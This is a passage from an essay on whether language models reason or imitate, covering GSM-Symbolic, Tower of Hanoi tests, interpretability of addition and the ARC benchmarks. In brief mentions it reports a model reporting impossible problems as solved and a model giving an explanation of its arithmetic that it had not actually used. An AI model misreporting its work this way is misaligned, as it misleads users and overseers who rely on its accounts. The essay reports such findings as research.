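The orbit network predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly without learning gravity, so accuracy alone doesn't show how a system gets its answers. School arithmetic is a good subject for studying how language models get theirs, because the rules are well known and a researcher can change a problem's wording or numbers without changing the method for solving it.

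### The stochastic parrot

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) made the most famous version of the imitation claim in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They described a language model as a system that haphazardly joins sequences of words from its training data, according to how likely they are to go together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). They argued that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. In their view, its text seems coherent because readers can't help assuming that someone meant something by it.

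They also had evidence. BERT, the Google model Levine compared with children, had set records on tests of language understanding. Other researchers then removed accidental clues from test questions and showed that systems of this kind had been relying on those clues.

The argument concludes that the model has no access to meaning and that it works by stitching together what it has seen. The second conclusion could be false even if the first is true. A pocket calculator has no access to the meaning of "59 sheep", but it doesn't add by joining up remembered sums. Arithmetic therefore mainly tests the second conclusion.

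That conclusion doesn't follow from how the model learned, because a network trained only to predict text could either store sums or calculate them. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could memorise every sum. But there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than any training set contains, so a model that reliably adds unfamiliar ones must be calculating somehow.

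In her 2026 article, Bender suggests that language models only model the distribution of word forms, and that the people testing them mistake this for reasoning. But a model could do both, because calculating a sum may be how it gets the distribution right. She also argues that claims about a model's capabilities are unsupported without a theory of how it produces its answers. Researchers have tried to meet this reasonable demand by altering problems and watching for mistakes, and by tracing the calculation through the network.

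### Oliver's kiwis

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 word problems that require only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By 2024 the best models were getting about 95 percent of its test questions right, but the questions had been public for three years, so the models may have scored well because they had trained on them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the questions into templates whose names and numbers could vary. They generated 50 versions of each and tested 25 models on them.

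They also made some questions longer. In one, the task is to find the price of a 60-minute phone call that costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute afterwards, which comes to $31. In the longest version, the price falls again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and bills over $10 get a 25 percent discount. The call then costs $24 before the discount and $18 after it.

A further set added a clause that sounds relevant but changes nothing. Here is one problem in both versions, slightly reworded:

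- *Without the clause:* Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many does he have?
- *With the clause:* The same, except that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average.

The answer to both is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

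| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were probably matching each problem to similar ones in their training data rather than reasoning. The evidence for this is much stronger in some columns than in others.

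New names and numbers made little difference to the better models. Each model's score varied between the 50 sets, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. This is what one would expect from chance, though Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it striking and said one wouldn't expect it from a pupil who understood the mathematics. If a pupil had an 80 percent chance of getting each question right, which is roughly how well these two models did, the pupil's scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically differ by about 18.

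The drop in scores from the original questions to the new ones is also doubtful. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected in 2025 that Mirzadeh's team had used the wrong statistical test. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their choice but accept that the drops are not significant under the other test. They also note that 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical new set, which is what contamination would produce. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so slightly easier numbers in those questions would produce the same pattern. The new versions did have more three-digit answers, although the two models the researchers checked had little trouble with arithmetic of that size.

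The irrelevant clause is much better evidence, because GPT-4o's fall of 32 points is far too large to be chance. Several models still made the mistake when the researchers put eight solved versions of the same question before the altered one. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies at current prices, and the question mentions that prices were 10 percent lower last year. The bill is $291, but o1-preview took off 10 percent and answered $261.90. The models seem to have learned that every number in a word problem is meant to be used, which is true of nearly all the word problems on the web.

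Some of the clauses might also mislead people. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. A careful reader could suspect that the donation is meant to affect the answer, because people usually mention things for a reason. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't report pupils' scores for comparison.

Accuracy on these problems ranged widely, from 18 percent for Phi-3-mini to 77 percent for o1-preview. If every model were a parrot in the sense of the 2021 paper, one might expect them all to fail. A model that gets the kiwi problem right has somehow learned, mostly from text, that a small kiwi still counts as a kiwi.

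### Towers and boats

A year later, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. The researchers used puzzles whose difficulty they could increase one step at a time, because they distrusted ordinary mathematics tests. People had done better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, which suggests that the 2025 edition was easier. But the models did worse on it, possibly because they had seen the older questions in training.

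The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player has to move the stack to another peg. The player may move only one disk at a time and may not put a disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31, 8 need 255 and 10 need 1,023. The researchers asked for the complete list of moves, and a program checked each one.

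On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. On harder ones the reasoning models were ahead, until both kinds got almost none right. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight or nine disks for several of the models. Giving the reasoning models the algorithm didn't help. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, these models also wrote less working, although most had plenty of room left.

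In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs can cross in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke a rule after about four moves, though it made about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi.

Lawsen (2025) replied to Shojaee and colleagues within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest point was that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs can't cross with a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but replied that most of the models had already failed at three pairs, where a solution exists.

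Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' output limits. At about ten tokens per move, however, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and the models were failing well before that. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, quoting one that said it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This doesn't explain the failures either. With eight disks, the first illegal move came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early wouldn't make a move illegal. Another team repeated the puzzle with up to eight disks in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) and never saw a model's answer cut short.

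A more convincing explanation is that small errors add up, although the simplest version, which assumes a constant error rate, doesn't fit the data. If a model gets each token right with probability p, it gets T tokens right in a row with probability p^T. For p = 0.9999 and T = 10,000 that is about 37 percent, so even a very reliable system will usually fail at a long enough task. With a constant error rate, a first error at around move 40 suggests a rate of about 2.5 percent per move, and a model would then complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always completed them.

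*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) contains a more refined version, in which small random errors accumulate during the calculation. Its test asked models for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the labels scrambled so that a memorised solution would be useless. Accuracy collapsed as c increased, much as Shojaee's team had found, and it followed the curve that the error model predicted. The same kind of curve fitted a different task, in which models had to pick numbers from a list to get the largest sum without choosing two neighbours. Accumulating errors also explain why supplying the algorithm didn't help, if the models already had the method and made errors while carrying it out.

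The river crossing result is harder to explain this way, because 11 moves give errors little chance to add up. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that river crossings with three or more pairs are rare on the web, while the Tower of Hanoi is common. If so, performance depended more on the puzzle's familiarity than on its length, as the imitation claim predicts. The river crossing result is the best evidence for that claim in either Apple paper.

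Lawsen's remaining test is weak evidence for either side. He asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked, but he ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data. They compare a model that uses tools to a student who wants software to do the integrals in a calculus exam. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands.

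These were models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models have little trouble with newly written exam questions, which serve much the same purpose as changing the numbers. In the Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026), a reporter gave three systems the papers from South Korea's latest university entrance exam. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got all 46 mathematics questions right, using code to check two of them. The free version of Perplexity answered 45 and got 44 right. The free version of ChatGPT got 32 right, mostly because it marked 12 answers as unconfirmed.

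*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) paired solvable engineering problems with impossible versions of them. According to its full title, a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved. On 25 of the solvable problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right in all three runs, while its GPT-6 Sol was right in all three on only 16.

### Three ways to add

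In all these tests, researchers infer a model's method from its mistakes. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find the method directly, by working out what a network's internal signals represent and how they combine. Addition was one of their first successes.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a tiny transformer to add as if on a clock with 113 hours, where 0 comes after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it got the training sums right and almost all the others wrong, so it had memorised the answers. After much more training on the same sums, it got the others right too.

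The researchers worked out what it was now doing. It treated each number a as an angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number, and combined the angles with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

This is like turning a pointer by a steps, then by b more, and seeing where it ends up. For every possible answer c, the network then calculated a score equivalent to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct. With a single value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network added the scores for several values. When the researchers removed those frequencies from the calculation, the network failed.

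The training data contained only numbers and sums, with no angles or cosines, so the network can't have copied this method. The training goal was the same when the network was memorising as when it was calculating. A network trained to predict therefore doesn't necessarily work by matching.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how several language models, including versions of Llama 3, do arithmetic. It found that a small share of the neurons did most of the computation, and that each responded to a simple pattern. One neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, for example, and make every number in that range more likely. Another might do the same for numbers with a particular last digit. Enough of these overlapping rules of thumb will usually make the correct answer the most likely. Switching off the neurons behind one rule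 reduced accuracy mainly on the sums to which it applied.

This resembles the Othello networks' representation of the board, which was incomplete but good enough for most purposes. It is neither a table of answers nor the method taught in school.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic followed a single sum, 36 + 59, through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found two paths working in parallel:

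1. One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "about 36" with "about 60" and arrived at roughly 92.
2. The other path worked out the last digit exactly. It registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, so the sum had to end in 5.

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the correct answer. A rough estimate and an exact last digit are enough because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be accurate to within five.

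The researchers then asked the model how it had found the answer. It gave the textbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and add the tens. This wasn't the method they had seen inside the model. The imitation claim describes the explanation very well but the calculation badly, because the training text has countless explanations of carrying, while people rarely write down anything like the two paths.

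A component of the last-digit path was also active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, where no sum was written out. The model could find the year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal's first volume. A memorised answer to "36 + 59" would not have helped it do this.

These studies provide part of the theory Bender asked for, but only for short calculations. Language models may use quite different methods to multiply long numbers or to decide whether small kiwis count towards a total, and the models in the two studies are now well behind the best ones.

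### How widely a procedure holds

All these methods come from examples, but they differ in how far they extend beyond those examples. A table of answers covers only the sums in it. A collection of rules of thumb works wherever enough of the rules apply. An estimate combined with an exact last digit works as long as the estimate is close enough, and carrying works for numbers of any length if every step is done correctly. "Pattern matching" is a natural name for using the table and "reasoning" for carrying, but there is no obvious point between them where one becomes the other. It is more useful to ask how widely a procedure works. The rule "use every number in the problem" works for almost every textbook exercise but fails on the problem about Oliver's kiwis.

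People use the same kinds of shortcut as AI models. A child adding 6 and 9 can write down 5 and carry 1 because they have memorised that the sum is 15. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary school pupils that there were 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Most of the pupils calculated an answer from the two numbers. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people also explain their own choices poorly, often giving a plausible reason instead of the real one.

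Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a cruder version of this comparison in 2022 when he tweeted "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender considers this an attempt to deflect a description that undermined OpenAI's claims, and the comparison doesn't prove that models think as people do. But it does mean that a system's reliance on shortcuts isn't enough to show that it can't reason, because the pupils in Grenoble also relied on shortcuts and they could reason.

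Researchers have to ask closely related questions many times to find out how widely a procedure holds. Melanie Mitchell recommends something like this in The Yale Review. She points out that psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments, and that AI researchers mostly haven't adopted their methods.

A team at Google built a test on this principle. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, arranged in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

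The researchers tested 18 models, and the five best gave the right answer 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often each model was consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. By that measure, the same five averaged 86 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. The weakest of the models whose results they highlight scored 18.6 percent, although it nearly always got at least one answer right in each group.

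Part of the fall from about 97 percent to 86 percent is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with random errors, will get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure is therefore not evidence of a failure that the first score missed, but it is more relevant to anyone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised.

The test also makes the models look less reliable than they are on easy questions in general, because each group began with a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and the researchers chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Those models dated from the first half of 2026, and Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the questions over the following six months. It also invites the public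 to submit new questions that models still get wrong.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. More reasoning time helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text or symbols. Most of the remaining errors therefore have little to do with arithmetic or wording. In the mug question, for example, the counting is trivial once one can see which mugs are steaming.

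## The ARC puzzles, a test built to defeat memorisation

Changing the wording of a familiar problem tests how widely a learned procedure works. François Chollet, who had complained of "cargo-cult practices" in machine learning, wanted a harder test, with problems whose rules a system couldn't have seen before. In 2019 he published one, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with a theory of what it should measure.

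### Why Chollet distrusted skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that developers can make a program skilled at almost any task, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it enough practice, so its skill is little evidence of how it would cope with something new. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, some teams found within days how to beat it reliably.

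He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills over a range of tasks, and he related it to three quantities. *Priors* are what the system knows before it starts, *experience* is what it learns from in training, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the task lies from anything it has practised. In simplified form:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

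If two players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new game, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent.

Chollet defines generalisation difficulty using the lengths of computer programs. If s is the shortest program that solves the task and t is the shortest program that handles the training examples, the difficulty is H(s | t) / H(s), where H(s) is the length of s and H(s | t) is the length still needed when t is already available. The difficulty is 0 if t already solves the task, in which case even a perfect score gets no credit, and 1 if t is no help. No general method exists for finding the shortest program, so the formula can guide the design of a test but can't produce a score for a real system.

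*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. This seems right, since a judge who took forty years to learn how to weigh evidence may still weigh it better than anyone else.

### A puzzle about holes

An ARC puzzle consists of small coloured grids. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes grids with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and two to six demonstrations of an input turning into an output. The solver has to work out the rule, which changes from puzzle to puzzle, and apply it to a new input.

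Here is a simplified version of a puzzle from the original set, where a dot is a black cell, G is green and Y is yellow:

```
First demonstration
. . . . .         . . . . .
. G G G .         . G G G .
. G . G .   -->   . G Y G .
. G G G .         . G G G .
. . . . .         . . . . .

Second demonstration
. . . . .         . . . . .
. G G G .         . G G G .
. G . . .   -->   . G . . .
. G G G .         . G G G .
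. . . . .         . . . . .

New input
. . . . . . . . . .
. G G G G . G G G .
. G . . G . G . G .
. G G G G . G . G .
. . . . . . . . . .
```

The green shape in the first demonstration encloses a black cell, which turns yellow. The second shape has a gap on its right, and nothing changes. The rule is to fill enclosed spaces with yellow. In the new input, the two cells inside the left-hand shape therefore turn yellow, and the right-hand shape stays as it is because it is open at the bottom.

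Another rule fits both demonstrations: turn a black cell yellow if it has green immediately to its left and right. On the new input, this rule leaves the real hole black, fills the open shape and colours the strip between the two shapes. To reject it, a solver needs the idea of an inside and an outside. Chollet limited the puzzles to ideas like this, including objects, counting and simple geometry, that psychologists think people have from early childhood. He did this so that neither people nor machines would have an advantage in prior knowledge.

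### Three versions in seven years

| Version | What the solver gets | People | Models around release | Best score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grids, often with one simple rule | About 64% on average | About 20% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Grids, often with several interacting rules | About 60% on average | Below 5% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Games without instructions | Solved every game | Below 1% | 81.2% or 100%, depending on the set-up |

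The organisers describe the puzzles as easy for humans, but average human scores on the first two versions are well short of perfect. For ARC-AGI-2, they kept only puzzles that at least two people in their test group had solved. Each puzzle is therefore solvable by humans, though a typical person will miss many of them.

Scores on the first version stayed low for five years. Language models that set records on other tests scored almost zero, and the best entries were hand-written programs. In 2024 the competition record rose from 33 to 55.5 percent, according to ARC Prize (2024), the organisation that runs the tests. The Decoder's *the arc benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless ai optimization* reports that OpenAI's o3-preview scored over 75 percent that December. The computing was estimated at the time to cost about $20 per puzzle, and a run with 172 times as much computing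 reached 87.5 percent.

ARC-AGI-2 was a response to such spending. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the first ARC-AGI-2 competition got 24 percent right at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 percent, and three other teams also passed the 85 percent needed for the main prize. Their programs are open source and run offline. Commercial models did slightly better, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 leads ARC Prize's table of results with 95.8 percent.

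### Reasoning, search and practice

Three methods account for most of this progress. The first is long reasoning, in which a model generates a rule, applies it to the demonstrations, checks the output for errors and revises the rule. Some teams build the same cycle into a program that calls the model repeatedly. ARC Prize (2025) calls these cycles "refinement loops" and treats them as the main advance of that year.

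Another method is to search through programs for one that turns each input into its output. Case and Danger did this without a neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their system gives priority to short programs that fit the demonstrations, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural network that won the competition in 2025, it scored 31.53 percent on the leaderboard.

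The third method is training on similar puzzles, which Chollet had most wanted to make useless. Cognizant's laboratory trained a network of only 75 million weights on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. It solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but only about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Some of this fall is due to the harder puzzles, since general models with similar scores on the first version also fell. Reflection's Beam 1.0 dropped from 74 to 23.5 percent, and Thinking Machines' Inkling from 79.5 to 36.5 percent. But the specialised network fell furthest, which suggests that it had partly learned the set of rules used in the first version.

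Large models have also been trained on related puzzles. In its 2025 report, ARC Prize warned of overfitting that depends on knowledge of the benchmark. It cited Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's correct colour names for the digits in its reasoning, although the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Even though the model can't have memorised the answers to secret puzzles, training on many related ones lowers the generalisation difficulty and raises the experience in Chollet's formula, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence.

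*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the test's three versions, found systems with similar accuracy whose cost-efficiency differed more than a thousandfold. Accuracy alone therefore can't measure intelligence as Chollet defined it. The high scores still refute the idea that models can only return stored answers. The test also detected a real change, because the large gains came when systems began to work on each puzzle at length instead of answering at once.

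### The rule behind a correct answer

Melanie Mitchell's group asked whether models solve such puzzles using the rule the designer intended. The group had already built ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles arranged around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". In a 2025 study, Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave these puzzles to models including OpenAI's o3 and asked for both the output grid and a statement of the rule. They then compared the models' rules with those people had given.

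When the grids came as text, the best models produced correct outputs about as often as people did, but their rules captured the intended idea much less often. Some rules relied on details that happened to fit the demonstrations, such as the digits that stood for colours. When the grids came as images, the models got far fewer outputs right, but many of their rules were correct and the models failed to apply them. Accuracy alone overestimated the models' grasp of the ideas with text and may have underestimated it with images.

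This is the most direct evidence that a good ARC score can come from a shortcut. But it depends on what models write about their own methods, and Anthropic's study of addition found that a model described a method it hadn't used. A model might also apply the right idea but state it badly. The evidence covers models from 2025, and a shortcut that works on simple puzzles should fail more often on ARC-AGI-2, where the best models now get nearly everything right.

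### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to try actions to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it.

The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), measures intelligence by action efficiency, the number of moves a player needs to solve an unfamiliar game. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, if the second-best of ten first-time players needs h actions to finish a level and the model needs a, the model scores (h/a)², capped at 1. A model that takes twice as many actions as that player scores 25 percent.

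People solved all 135 games. The best model at release, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 percent. The models were failing to finish most of the levels, since even the harsh squaring can't explain a score that low. The organisers planned to stop a model once it had used five times the human number of actions, and finishing a level just before that limit would still earn 4 percent.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs to find out why. The most common problem was that a model understood what an action did without understanding the game. In an example from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered early that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container first to copy the target picture. Models also confused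 new games with old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, because the screen had something like bricks at the top and a paddle. The imitation claim describes this error well, since resemblance to the training data outweighed what was happening on the screen.

Scores then rose quickly, partly because of a dispute about memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8 percent in July. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that this was puzzling because the same model had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. The official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action. With two settings enabled, one that kept the reasoning and one that summarised older material, the model scored 38.3 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. A person who forgot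 their reasoning after each move would also play badly, so the lower score reflected the set-up as well as the model.

Chollet accepted such settings if they were available to every customer and the developer hadn't made them for the benchmark. He still rejected software built for the games themselves, and an earlier test with Duke University shows why. Claude Opus 4.6, running inside a hand-made program, scored 97.1 percent on a game the program's designers knew and 0 percent on one they didn't.

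In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with ARC Prize's standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it selects. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning, it scored 99.9 percent, at a cost of about $19,000. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels. By November, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent with an adapter and 70.3 percent without, while Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard conditions with 81.2 percent. A player who used about 19 percent more actions than the human baseline on every level would score 70.3 percent, so even GPT-6.2 Astra's lower score is close to human performance.

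GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, invented a shorthand for the current position and used both to plan. It built this world model while playing games it had never seen, and its plans worked. Vafa and colleagues found no such model in their orbit network. GPT-6 Astra's result is strong evidence against the imitation claim, at least for models of this generation.

It is weaker evidence that the models learn as efficiently as people in Chollet's full sense. The scoring counts moves in the game, which measures new experience well, but it ignores computation and everything the model learned beforehand, so it takes almost no account of priors. People also bring a childhood and a long evolutionary history to the games, and nobody knows how to compare those with a training run on the same scale.

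The organisers plan to respond with another test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. They want it to require new ideas instead of applying known ones. New versions can keep revealing gaps between people and machines, but the gap on the third version nearly closed within eight months, and a gap that closes so quickly is a poor basis for predicting what AI will be unable to do.

### Whether "smarter" needs a single scale

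Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, which makes "smarter than humans" meaningless, and that no mind is general. The ARC results support his premise about dimensions. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 81.7 and 83.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55 and 72.44 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who treated the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles as a measure of general intelligence would have missed this difference.

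Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, describes the same unevenness in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a small keyboard into a games console. There were no public instructions, so the model used the code of two existing apps to work out how to control the keys, then wrote six games. Mollick still calls it only "almost" an AGI because it falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

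Yet models' scores on different benchmarks largely rise together. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues found that a single number for each model accounted for about 80 percent of the variation in many language models' scores on a set of standard tests. The likely reason is that larger networks and more training improve most abilities at once.

The two findings are compatible. Suppose one model scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in games, and its successor scores 99 and 60. Both scores rose, so a single number captures much of the difference between the models, but each model still scores much higher in mathematics than in games. The fact that both scores rose also doesn't prove that a single underlying ability caused the rise.

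"Smarter" doesn't always need a single scale. If one mind is at least as good as another at everything relevant and better at something, it is smarter however you weight the abilities. A scale is necessary only when each is better at something. For example, Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led an index of nine evaluations with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, but was behind Opus 5.5 in programming and behind three other models in knowledge work. Slightly different weights could have reversed the order. Kelly is right about such comparisons, which include most of those between people and today's models. But he is wrong that the phrase has no meaning, because a machine that outperformed people at every intellectual task would be smarter than them whatever the weights.

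Chollet partly shares Kelly's view of generality. He notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but bad at finding the longest one, although the two problems look almost the same. Human intelligence suits the problems that people have faced, and Chollet wanted to measure ability within that range. But a mind doesn't have to be universal to have a wider range than any person. Kelly also held that every design trades one ability against another. The ARC-AGI-2 results don't show such a trade-off, because general-purpose models now score higher than the best competition entries built for the test. However, the competition entries had to run on far less computing power.

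### The exchange in *Nature*

Early in 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and two colleagues argued in *Nature* that human-level general intelligence had arrived. They define general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability across domains such as language, mathematics and practical reasoning, and don't require perfection or ability at everything, since no person has either. They cite a version of Alan Turing's test in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, and they note that people attribute intelligence to one another based on what they do. They accept that models need far more data than children, but don't think slow learning rules out general intelligence.

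Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in the same journal that this mistakes statistical approximation for intelligence. They argue that a system can produce the outputs of an intelligent person across many subjects because it has fitted a vast record of such outputs, and that wider coverage improves the approximation but doesn't turn it into intelligence.

The two sides could agree about every score and still disagree about whether broad and competent performance is sufficient for intelligence. Chen and colleagues say it is, but their critics say it also matters how the system produces that performance. Chollet accepts neither criterion and asks instead how much experience the system needed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while Chollet's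 can be so narrow that the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The critics' premise is reasonable, and Mitchell's study is the kind of evidence it needs. But the small network that learned to add using angles was also fitting data, and it ended up calculating. The critics therefore need to specify something that an approximator can't do. If that is working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, the models of late 2026 can do it. If no behaviour would count against the objection, it may still be correct about the nature of intelligence, but it can't be used to predict whether the promised benefits of AI will arrive.

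## Mathematical problems that no one had solved

Levine argued that AI, as an approximator, can't answer Kac's question about hearing the shape of a drum. Her job candidates usually proposed training a network on a large set of recordings, but no set of recordings can settle a question about every possible drum. Levine said that AI doesn't know how to ask why a drum has its frequencies, whether two different drums could share them all, or how many such drums exist.

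A drum's pure tones are the solutions of ∇²u + k²u = 0, where u is the height of the vibrating skin at each point and k is proportional to the frequency. The skin can't move at the rim, so u is zero there, which allows only certain values of k. In 1992 Carolyn Gordon, David Webb and Scott Wolpert found two different eight-sided drums, each made of seven copies of the same triangle, that have the same values of k.

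One can show that the lists match by cutting and pasting. One cuts a vibration of the first drum into its seven triangles, then adds three of these pieces on each triangle of the second drum, some of them upside down. With the right choice of pieces, the sums join smoothly at the seams and are zero at the rim, so they form a vibration of the second drum at the same frequency. The procedure also works in the other direction.

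A language model that gives this answer today could be repeating it, because the proof has been in print for over thirty years. Testing Levine's claim requires questions that nobody had answered. AI systems settled several such questions in late 2026, including three that had been open for more than half a century.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out in a fairly regular way. The integral of 1/ln t from 2 to x is a good estimate of the number of primes up to x. For a million it gives about 78,627, and the true number is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the errors in this estimate to the zeta function, which starts from the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … and extends to complex numbers s. He conjectured that, apart from the negative even numbers, every s with ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly ½. If so, the error would never grow much faster than √x, and at a million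 it would be below about 550.

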